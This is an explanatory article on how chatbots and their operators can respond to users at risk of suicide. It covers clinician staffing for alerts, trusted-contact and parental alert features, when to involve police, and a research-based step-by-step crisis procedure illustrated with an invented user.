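Sona's July participants raised 284 alerts among 650 people in about 30 days. At that rate, 100,000 similar users would raise about 44,000 alerts a month. If each alert took half an hour of a clinician's time, including unanswered calls and notes, and each clinician had 30 hours a week for cases, the operator would need about 170 clinicians. The half hour is a guess, and the number of clinicians needed is proportional to it.

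That number is far too high for most chatbots. Of the 284 alerts, 234 came from the questionnaire and only 50 from conversations, and an operator that doesn't give everyone a depression questionnaire wouldn't get the questionnaire alerts. The July participants also had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and 20.5% of them screened positive at the start, compared with 13% in April, when the study had no such rule. On the other hand, Sona's participants were mostly employed, and employed people tend to have a lower risk of suicide. People who download an app because they are struggling might also raise more alerts than research volunteers.

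The table compares three estimates for 100,000 users. The third estimate uses OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is a much stricter criterion than the questionnaire's.

| Basis of the estimate | Alerts a month | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sona in July, all alerts | 43,700 | 170 |
| Sona in July, alerts from conversations only | 7,700 | 30 |
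| ChatGPT users with explicit planning or intent | 640 | 2.5 |

The last row assumes a perfect detector. The detector in the earlier example, which wrongly flags 1% of users who are not at risk, would flag about 1,130 of 100,000 users in a week. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would take 19 clinicians instead of 2.5. An operator could reduce the number of clinicians needed by having trained staff discard obvious false alarms first, as long as they didn't rush and discard real crises too.

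Even a small operator needs at least five full-time clinicians to keep one on duty for all 168 hours of the week, before allowing for holidays or two alerts at once. Sona's clinicians didn't work weekends, when eight of the 50 conversational alerts arrived. If an app promises users a call, its operator has to tell them when nobody is available to make it.

Under the same assumptions, ChatGPT would need about 20,000 clinicians for the roughly 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate. The difficulty of running a service that large, in many languages, helps explain why the largest companies prefer to involve people they don't employ.

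### Transferring users to a crisis service

In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, suggests that AI companies work with services such as 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what is going on. Therabot's button does part of this by connecting the user directly, but the user has to press it and then presumably start their story again.

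In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute, but warned that this would take time. It has since focused on alerts to friends and parents.

Transferring users to a crisis service moves the staffing problem there without reducing it. If one in ten of those 1.2 million people accepted a transfer, that would add about 510,000 conversations a month, nearly as many as the 600,000 monthly contacts 988 was recently handling. Many of these users live outside the United States, so 988 would not receive all the transfers, but services in other countries would also need more counselors. The benefit of warm handoffs from chatbots is still unproven.

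### Alerting a friend

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults nominate someone for ChatGPT to alert. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can choose one adult, who must accept an invitation within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers also see serious cause for concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief message that asks them to check in and doesn't include any of the chat.

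The design is thoughtful in that the user consents in advance, while presumably calmer, and gets a warning before anyone else is alerted. However, no professional speaks to the user at any point. Sona's clinicians ask screening questions and can write a safety plan, while a trusted contact has only a short notice, a link to advice and what they already know about their friend. The contact may also be asleep and not see a message sent at 2 a.m. until morning.

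OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the feature is not an emergency service and that users should not rely on it alone. The feature doesn't work in business or school workspaces. The page describes alerts only for conversations about suicide, whereas the May announcement referred to self-harm more generally, so someone who injures themselves without wanting to die may not be covered.

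The biggest limitation of ChatGPT's trusted contacts feature is probably that people don't know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and asked the voice version of ChatGPT about the feature. It suggested that she might be thinking of another app. Nothing in the sign-up process had mentioned trusted contacts. OpenAI told NPR that it was working on adding the feature to the voice version, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

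Suicide prevention specialists see some value in letting users set up a contact in advance. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the nonprofit Now Matters Now, held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts. They wanted to choose the contact while they were thinking clearly. But the participants belonged to peer support groups and already knew how much talking to someone can help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant, because they often believe they are a burden on others.

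Wilcox called the feature "a small step in the right direction". She pointed out that a user can switch to an account with no contact, and that the user could feel more strain if the other person doesn't accept the invitation. OpenAI recommends talking to the person first, which is sensible but means having part of the conversation that the user may be using ChatGPT to avoid.

### Alerting a parent

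Parental alerts, which began in September 2025, are also opt-in. The parent and the teenager must both agree to link their accounts, according to Fortune (2026). Parents can then receive alerts in limited high-risk situations, after a staff review. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026. Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, but the parent is told, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

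OpenAI has said it would rather raise some false alarms with parents than stay silent, but Common Sense Media's researchers found that parents received few alerts. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), they set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents' accounts, and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of the new accounts produced an alert. Tech Times UK reported the overall count in its headline, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

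OpenAI objected that the link between two accounts takes several hours to become active and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, answered that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports both positions. The count of two in 450 is hard to interpret because not every prompt would have justified an alert, though an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts should usually trigger one.

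The testers did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects, and they infer that alerts depend more on this history than on how serious a message is. If they are right, this would reduce false alarms but fail a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. The testers also registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. Those accounts never switched to the teenage version over many days of testing, so a teenager who lies about their age at sign-up may never get its protections.

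An alert can also go to a parent who is a cause of the teenager's distress. Even if the alert leaves out the details, the parent learns that their child has been talking to someone about what happens at home. Alerts would be safer if teenagers could choose another trusted adult to receive them, such as an aunt or a school counselor. In August 2025 OpenAI was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers, with parental oversight, but trusted contacts in ChatGPT are still available only to adults.

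### Whether to contact others without consent

All the arrangements described so far depend on users signing up, answering the phone or at least giving the operator their details. The hardest disagreement is about people who do none of these things, or who ask the chatbot not to tell anyone.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025, was one of them. According to NPR, her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how serious her distress was. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had used it for recipes and cover letters, but also as a therapist named Harry, with a prompt she had found on Reddit. WKBW reports that the prompt told ChatGPT not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private.

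When Rottenberg wrote about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and listed several steps, including seeing a therapist, making a safety plan and calling 988. It is unclear whether she contacted 988, and her mother, Laura Reiley, says her daughter was unable to act on much of the advice. At the time, OpenAI did not let users name a trusted contact.

The case for contacting someone anyway is very strong here. Rottenberg had moved in with her parents, who were already finding her doctors and a therapist, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. One message could have reached people in the same house who were ready to help. An unwanted call can cause anger and embarrassment, but people can recover from both. Reiley has also argued that human therapists must follow rules that limit confidentiality when a client is in danger, while chatbots have no such duty. Futurism's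 *Matter of Life and Death* quotes her as writing that ChatGPT had helped her daughter build a "black box" around her distress.

The same case also shows the difficulty with this argument. Rottenberg had a human therapist who could have acted on a disclosure, but she never made one. She may have told ChatGPT so much because she believed it would tell nobody. If she had known that it might alert her parents, she might have told it nothing, and there would have been nothing to trigger an alert. Reiley believes that her daughter would have opened up to the people around her without the chatbot, which is possible but can't be known.

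There is some evidence that people hold back when they expect a response. Blanchard and Farber, for example, surveyed therapy clients who held back because they feared a forced hospital stay. Glasner and colleagues suspect that warning Sona's users about a possible call led some to underreport their thoughts, and that some of those who didn't answer were avoiding contact, but they could not measure either effect. An operator could avoid the problem by not telling users about its policy, but this would work only until the first user found out. Users are also entitled to know who may read their messages.

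Contacting anyone also raises a privacy problem, because the operator needs the user's identity and often their location or another person's details. China's draft rules would require providers to collect emergency contacts from minors and older people in advance. Users who chose a chatbot for its anonymity would lose it, even if they never had a crisis.

The objection is strongest when the contact is the police. In the United States, welfare checks often mean a visit from armed officers, and some encounters between police and people in a mental health crisis have ended in injury or death. Even a calm visit can frighten someone and alert the neighbors to the crisis. Errors would be common if software made the decision. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged more than seven users for each one it flagged correctly, and police would visit them all. Sona's clinicians called for a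 welfare check after only one of 365 alerts. They never spoke to most of the people who raised alerts, so they may have missed others in danger, but the low number shows that human assessment can prevent many unnecessary visits.

Glasner and colleagues also warn that routing people to emergency services can undermine their trust and autonomy. They suggest contacting the person's own therapist or doctor first when it is safe, since most of the people Sona's clinicians reached were already in treatment. That would usually be less frightening than a police visit, and the therapist would already know the person's history.

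### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI treats danger to other people differently from danger to the user. In August 2025 it said it might refer imminent threats against others to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, citing the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it mentions crisis resources, encouragement to seek emergency help, parental alerts and the trusted contacts OpenAI was about to introduce, but not the police.

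Minors may be an exception. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be "very reasonable" to notify the authorities when a young person talked seriously about suicide and the company could not reach their parents, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users*. A pledge quoted in *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* committed the company to contacting the authorities in such cases if harm was imminent. OpenAI's later accounts of its parental alerts describe messages to parents but no contact with the authorities, so it is unclear whether the company has ever made such contact.

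For adults, OpenAI contacts only a person the user has chosen. This respects users' wishes, but it does nothing for someone like Rottenberg unless they set up the feature. A chatbot could still do more for such a person without telling anyone. Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's conversations for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do it. It could have offered to help her write two sentences to read aloud at her next appointment.

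Operators that contact people without asking at the time can at least make the policy hard to miss. One of Sona's participants wanted a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, with the words "before you click this button, we might call you". Another had been uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who phoned without warning, and said more notice would have helped.

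## A safe crisis procedure, step by step

Nobody has tested a complete crisis procedure for chatbots, so writing one means borrowing from human care. Professional guidance has mostly warned people against using chatbots. In its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), the American Psychological Association accepts that people turn to them partly because there are too few providers. But Ranganath (2025), in *We're amid major mental health crisis, need solutions not AI*, quotes the association as calling chatbots' ability to guide someone safely through a crisis "limited and unpredictable". In June 2026 the association published a guide for patients, which epocrates describes as the field's first attempt at usable rules.

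More specific advice is coming. After a March 2026 workshop, the nonprofit Partnership on AI promised in *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* to provide three to five best practices. Its later overview, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, sorts companies' current responses into six types and lists open problems, such as what to do when users don't want a handoff. Crisis Text Line is also helping to write standards for products that young people use, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards*.

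Care provided by people has a clearer standard. In 2018 the National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention, an American public-private partnership, recommended that health services identify people at risk, make a safety plan with them, reduce their access to lethal means and contact them afterward. The procedure below builds on these recommendations.

| Step | What the chatbot or its operator does | Clinical practice behind it | Where the evidence comes from |
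|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain the limits | Tells users before any crisis what the chatbot can't do | Informed consent | Interviews about chatbots |
| 2. Ask directly | Asks plainly about thoughts of suicide | Screening and gatekeeper training | Trials in people |
| 3. Judge severity | Asks about plan, intent, access to means and past attempts | Risk assessment | Human care, where it predicts poorly |
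| 4. Withhold dangerous details | Declines without blame and keeps talking | Limiting access to means | Whole populations, so indirect for chatbots |
| 5. Refer and stay | Offers a service and starts a safety plan | Safety planning | Human care |
| 6. Respond to a "no" | Asks what stands in the way and offers a smaller step | Barrier reduction | Two online trials of prewritten messages, with mixed results |
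| 7. Escalate | Moves to more urgent help as danger rises | Levels of care | Human care, plus one small chatbot study |
| 8. Check in | Asks later how the person is | Caring contacts | Trials in people, with mixed results |
| 9. Review failures | Staff look for what went wrong | Quality improvement | Human care, mostly without randomization |

### Explaining the limits early

Tang and colleagues interviewed users and professionals, and both groups wanted chatbots to disclose their limits before anyone runs into them. One user asked for something close to informed consent, with the chatbot explaining what it can and can't do. A professional compared this with her duty to tell every patient at the outset that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves. Another suggested something like a medication label that lists signs the tool has stopped helping.

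A short notice could read: "I'm an AI and I make mistakes. If you mention suicide, I'll ask about your safety and suggest people who can help. No one is reading this chat as we talk." The last sentence has to be true, and an operator that may phone users or alert a contact must say so in the notice.

Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's conversations, told Psychiatric Times (2025) that chatbots should always remind users they are talking to a machine. Timing matters, because the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed disliked scripted warnings in the middle of a painful conversation. Nobody has tested whether an early notice makes a later limit hurt less. Tang and colleagues showed their interviewees six design ideas, so some of their agreement may reflect the ideas they were shown.

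### Asking about suicide

If a message is ambiguous, the chatbot should ask what the person means before it does anything else. A user in Tang and colleagues' study suggested asking, "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" If suicide is a possibility, the chatbot should then ask directly, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" A question like "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" invites the person to say no.

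Research suggests that asking people about suicide doesn't plant the idea, though many worry that it will. In 2005 Madelyn Gould and others randomly assigned 2,342 American high school students to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of those who had seen the questions reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before seemed, if anything, less distressed after being asked. The trial used a written questionnaire, which is more like a chatbot's question than a therapist's spoken question is. In 2014 Dazzi and others reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts.

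Avoiding the subject of suicide may also do harm. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of nearly 50 years of research in which programs that addressed suicide explicitly did better than those that didn't. In the paper's own test, 43 therapists and trainees rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, and the replies often failed to name the risk the user had described.

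It's much less certain that asking and then referring prevents suicide attempts. The Question, Persuade, Refer program trains ordinary people to do this as "gatekeepers", and a participant in the consultation by Saltz and Leibowicz wondered whether chatbots could fill the same role. In a 2008 trial in 32 American schools, Wyman and others found that the training improved staff members' knowledge and confidence. But the staff who then identified suicidal students more often were mainly those who had already been talking to students about distress. A 2015 trial by Wasserman and others covered 11,110 pupils in ten European countries. Training teachers as gatekeepers did not significantly reduce suicide attempts or severe suicidal thoughts over the next year, while a program that taught pupils about mental health roughly halved both.

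A chatbot can ask users about suicide with little risk of causing suicidal thoughts, but asking a good question and then giving a phone number may not help much.

### Judging severity

A professional in Tang and colleagues' study said she asks whether a person has a plan, has the means to carry it out, and has made a previous attempt, and her concern rises with each "yes". She also asks people to rate their intent from one to five. Therapists interviewed by Scholich and colleagues said they become blunt at this point and ask few open-ended questions.

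A chatbot can do the same in three or four short questions. When it asks whether the person has thought about how they would kill themselves, a yes or no is enough. The details wouldn't change what the chatbot does next, and asking for them would lead to a discussion of methods, which it is supposed to avoid. It also needs to ask about past attempts, because previous suicidal behavior is the best predictor of suicide and most chatbots have no record of it.

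Even the best predictor of suicide is weak. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. In 2022 England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence told clinicians not to use risk scales, or labels such as "low" and "high", to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. It told them to focus instead on what the person needs to stay safe.

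This is a serious objection to a chatbot that turns four answers into a risk score and saves it, but a weaker one to a chatbot that uses them to decide how urgently to act in the next ten minutes. The chatbot should never withdraw the referral, even if the answers are reassuring, since people hide their intentions and can get worse within the hour.

### Withholding dangerous details without blame

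The case for withholding information on suicide methods comes from research on physical access to them. In 2016 Zalsman and others reviewed 1,797 studies and found that the evidence for restricting access to lethal means had grown stronger since 2005. Restricting access helps because intense crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. There is less evidence on advising individuals to restrict access, and much of it measures whether families store dangerous things more safely.

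Information is harder to restrict than objects because a person can look for it elsewhere. Refusing to provide it may still delay them, particularly if the chatbot then asks what is happening. The chatbot can also ask whether anything the person has thought of using is within reach, and whether someone could keep it for them tonight. The person doesn't have to say what it is.

Tang and colleagues found that users took refusals as judgments of themselves and preferred wording that attributed the refusal to the system's limits. One user praised Replika for saying it was still learning how to talk about a topic. Another suggested that a chatbot say "I'm an AI, not human, so I can make mistakes" and add that it hopes those mistakes don't hurt the user.

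These replies are kinder than "I can't discuss that", but the reason they give has to be true, and a model that withholds a dangerous fact usually isn't "still learning". It could instead write: "I don't give that information to anyone, because it could lead to someone's death. You haven't done anything wrong by asking, and I'd like to hear what tonight has been like." Whiteside wants "hard stops" on encouraging harm or romanticizing suicide, meaning that the chatbot refuses the content but continues the conversation.

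### Referring and staying present

Operators can't assume that a chatbot will make even a basic referral. Nepal and colleagues saw a referral in nearly every conversation they ran. However, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research in which chatbots recognized distress well but often failed to refer users to resources.

A good referral works where the user lives and is easy to use. Tang and colleagues' interviewees also wanted it to fit the person. One disabled user found the advice to take a walk outside "triggering". A professional suggested asking users which of two services they would be more likely to try, because even a small choice reminds people that they have some control.

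Chatbots also write too much. Across two scripted scenarios, the chatbots that Scholich and colleagues tested wrote an average of 1,415 words, while the therapists wrote 393. One therapist wanted the emergency number in the first sentence because a person under severe stress won't read a block of text. Another said she wouldn't rely on a client's promise to go to the emergency room and would stay on the phone until they had reached help. A chatbot can follow up in a more limited way by asking, "Did you get through?"

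While the chatbot stays with the user, it can help them write a safety plan, one question at a time. It can ask what tells them a bad night is coming, what has helped before, who they could be around, who they could tell, and how they could make their home safer tonight. Whiteside recommends small steps that give the user time, such as slow breathing, sleep, or contact with another person. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan by itself.

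The best-known evidence on safety plans comes from a 2018 study by Stanley and others in veterans' emergency departments. Among 1,640 patients, 3.03% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up calls had suicidal behavior over the next six months, compared with 5.29% of those who received usual care. That is about one fewer person with suicidal behavior for every 44 treated, though the study was not randomized. In 2021, Nuij and others combined six studies of similar plans, covering 3,536 participants, and found a 43% lower risk of suicidal behavior but no clear effect on suicidal thoughts.

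Clinicians helped write most of those plans. A person alone with a chatbot might write a worse plan, or a more honest one.

### When the person says no

If the person declines a suggested service, the chatbot should ask what makes it hard to use, answer truthfully, and offer a smaller step. Ajmani and colleagues call this a "bridge conversation". The chatbot helps the person choose someone to contact and work out what to say, rather than repeating a helpline number. One advocate the researchers interviewed suggested asking whether there is somewhere the person could go the next day, or someone they could turn to.

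Their survey is somewhat encouraging. After talking to a chatbot in a crisis, 20% of respondents sought professional care, 18% talked to someone they knew, and 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested. But it had no comparison group, and some respondents would probably have done these things anyway. The researchers also warn that a gradual approach may not suit someone who needs help immediately.

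### Escalating with the danger

The next table follows the order of the Columbia scale. Each row adds to the one above it, except the last, where speed matters more than conversation.

| What the person reports | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| A wish not to wake up, without a plan or intent | Keeps talking, offers a crisis line, and helps choose one person to contact |
| Active thoughts of suicide, without intent | Starts a safety plan, asks about putting means out of reach, and offers a live counselor if the operator has one |
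| Intent to act, or a plan | Uses short, direct sentences, urges contact with a crisis line or emergency services now, and keeps asking whether the person has got through |
| An injury, or an attempt under way | Gives the emergency number first, tells the person to get someone nearby, and asks nothing that could delay the call |

Therapists told Scholich and colleagues that they drop their usual nondirective manner in an emergency. "Please don't hesitate to reach out" is too soft for someone who has just said they intend to act tonight. A chatbot with no human staff must also avoid implying that anyone is coming. Zuromski and colleagues note that clinicians encourage contact with a parent or another trusted adult when the patient is a teenager. Before suggesting this, a chatbot should ask the teenager whether it is safe to tell that adult.

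### Checking in and reviewing failures

Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom studied follow-up contact among 843 people who had refused or dropped further treatment after a psychiatric hospital stay. Half, chosen at random, received short letters several times a year that expressed concern and asked for nothing. According to results published in 2001, their suicide rate was lower than the other half's for the first two years. Later trials of similar contacts have had mixed results.

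The next day, the chatbot could send a message that doesn't need a reply: "Last night was hard. How are you today? You don't have to answer." The lock-screen notification should reveal less, in case someone else sees it.

A professional in Tang and colleagues' study proposed a firmer check-in, in which the chatbot asks whom the person has called and relies on their wish not to disappoint it. This might get some people to call, but it would exploit an attachment that operators ought to be careful with. It would also give someone who hadn't called a reason to lie or avoid the chatbot.

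In the last step, the operator tracks outcomes and keeps improving the chatbot. This is also part of Zero Suicide, a framework that many American health systems use. Reviewers would look for missed disclosures, wrong phone numbers, false alarms that interrupted harmless conversations, and people who never came back after a crisis reply.

Reviewing how the chatbot handles crises requires records, but Ajmani and colleagues want operators to keep as few as possible, never train models on crisis conversations, and let users delete their data. An operator can largely reconcile these aims by recording which steps took place and whether the person reached anyone, but not what was said. Clinicians would read full transcripts only with the user's consent.

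### One conversation from start to finish

Dana is an invented user in the United States who has talked to a general-purpose chatbot for several weeks. When she first wrote about her divorce, it told her that it was an AI, that it would ask about her safety if she mentioned suicide, and that no one was reading the conversation.

Late one evening Dana writes that everyone would be better off without her. The chatbot replies, "That's a painful thing to believe. Are you having thoughts of suicide?" A banner with the crisis line number, 988, appears above the chat and stays there. Dana answers that she is, sometimes.

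The chatbot replies, "Thank you for telling me. Have you thought about how you would do it, and do you think you might act on it tonight? A yes or no is fine." Dana has thought about how, but doesn't intend to do anything tonight. She has never attempted suicide. The chatbot asks whether what she has thought of using is within reach, and she says it's in the apartment. Then she asks a question about it, and the answer could put her in danger.

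The chatbot declines: "I don't give that information to anyone, because it could kill you. You haven't done anything wrong by asking. Could a neighbor keep it for you tonight?" Dana says the woman across the hall is still up.

"Good. You don't have to tell her why. You can also call or text 988 from here, and I'll still be here afterward. Which would be easier?"

"Neither. They'll send the police."

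This chatbot asks whether that has happened to her before, rather than repeating the number or dropping the subject as many would. She says it hasn't, but it happened to a friend. The chatbot replies, "Then I can see why you'd worry. It's rare, but I can't promise it never happens. Is there one person you'd want to tell about tonight?"

Dana mentions her sister, who will be asleep, but doesn't know what to write to her. The chatbot suggests "I'm having a bad night and I don't want to be alone with it. Can you call when you're up?" Dana changes "bad" to "rough" and sends it. She takes the thing across the hall. When she comes back, the chatbot asks whether her thoughts have become stronger or weaker. Together they write down what to do if the thoughts return before morning, with 988 as the last line.

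If Dana had said she meant to act that night, the chatbot would have urged her to call 988 or 911 at once and brought up her sister only later. The next afternoon, the chatbot asks Dana how she is, and she says her sister phoned at seven.

A clinician who reviewed the conversation might still fault the chatbot for relying on Dana's word that she had given the thing away and for never asking whether she had been drinking. Real conversations would also be messier, and many people in Dana's position would have stopped replying after the second question.

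### When the app can't hold a conversation

Some operators can't offer any of this. A small wellness app, for example, might have prewritten exercises, a text box for journal entries, and no staff. Such an app can't respond sensibly to whatever a suicidal person might write next, so ending the exchange may be the best it can do, though the wording still matters.

The left column below, read from top to bottom, is a complete message for American users. The right column compares each line with a bare notice that reads "Service unavailable. Please try again later."

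| Limited response | Purpose | Effect of the bare notice |
|---|---|---|
| "It sounds as if you may be thinking about suicide. We're sorry things are this painful." | Names the risk and shows concern | Ignores what the person wrote |
| "If you might act on these thoughts, or you're hurt, call 911 now." | Puts the most urgent help near the top | Gives someone in danger no direction |
| "This app only has prewritten exercises, and nobody reads what you type. You did nothing wrong by writing it." | Gives the true reason and removes blame | Looks like a fault, or a reaction to the person |
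| "To reach a trained counselor at any hour, tap to call 988 or tap to text." | Offers two routes, one tap each | Leaves the person to search |
| "Something putting you off? Tap a reason: the police, not serious enough, I just want to chat." | Opens a short prewritten answer to each worry | Ends the exchange |
| "Or send this to someone you trust: 'I'm having a hard night. Can you call me?'" | Gives a smaller step to people who won't use a crisis line | Leaves the person alone with the problem |
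| "Your journal and exercises are still open. If we misunderstood, tap here to go back." | Keeps what the app can safely offer and corrects false alarms | Takes everything away |

"Try again later" is the worst part of the bare notice, because a person in crisis who follows it will wait for something that will never be able to help them. The limited response includes all of the five safety behaviors defined by Santos and colleagues except the invitation to keep talking, while the bare notice includes none of them.

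Published protocols include some of these steps. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), written to comply with California's companion chatbot law, commits its chatbot Pi to acknowledging the user's distress, encouraging them to seek support and directing them to local crisis services. The menu of reasons comes from the Koko trial, which is the closest any part of the message has come to being tested.

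The message still turns someone away, so the app's makers should try to reduce how often it's needed. If an app can't handle an honest answer to "How are you really feeling tonight?", it shouldn't put an empty text box under that question. It could offer buttons instead, including one that opens the crisis page.

### Where experts disagree

Experts disagree about whether practices from human care belong in a chatbot. Partnership on AI lists this among the field's open problems, and Zuromski and colleagues urge caution. A teacher trained as a gatekeeper usually knows the pupil and will see them again. The same words from a chatbot may carry less weight, or people may find it easier to respond truthfully.

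Sources disagree more about how much support the chatbot should give. The American Psychological Association wants AI to complement a relationship with a licensed professional. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed thought it could provide first aid or triage, while others wanted it to defer to humans immediately. A clinician interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues would let a chatbot tailor public information to someone's circumstances but not act as a therapist. An advocate who runs a support group for obsessive-compulsive disorder added that reassurance can feed the compulsion to seek more of it, so comforting the user is sometimes the wrong response.

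Whether a chatbot should withdraw depends largely on what people would do if it did. Suppose 30 of every 100 users would then contact a person, compared with 20 if it kept talking. Withdrawing would get ten more people to human help but leave 70 with neither a person nor the chatbot. Whether that is better overall depends on what the chatbot would have done for those 70, and the evidence on this is poor. Zuromski and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of student users said an AI companion had stopped them from attempting suicide, an encouraging but self-reported result. They also cite a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content.

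Tang and colleagues don't settle whether chatbots should support users in crisis. Requiring chatbots to meet clinical ideals or refuse hurts people with no other support, but if everyone accepts chatbot support as inevitable, it may replace care that works better. The procedure above leans toward keeping the chatbot in the conversation, because most of its steps lead the user to another person, and an operator can shorten it if its chatbot handles those steps badly.

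Experts also disagree on how long a chatbot should keep trying to connect a user to help. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study would continue until the client was connected. But a user told Tang and colleagues that being sent to a doctor felt "infantilizing", because he had a telephone and knew doctors existed. Ajmani and colleagues suggest motivational interviewing, a counseling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of pressing the counselor's reasons on them.

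Both sides have a point, and they may have different users in mind. If someone with a passing wish not to wake up declines help, the chatbot can reasonably ask once why, then mention help again only when the conversation shifts or the next day. If someone intends to act tonight, the chatbot should keep mentioning emergency help, even if it annoys them. Nobody has compared these two approaches in real users, so the number of times to ask remains a guess.
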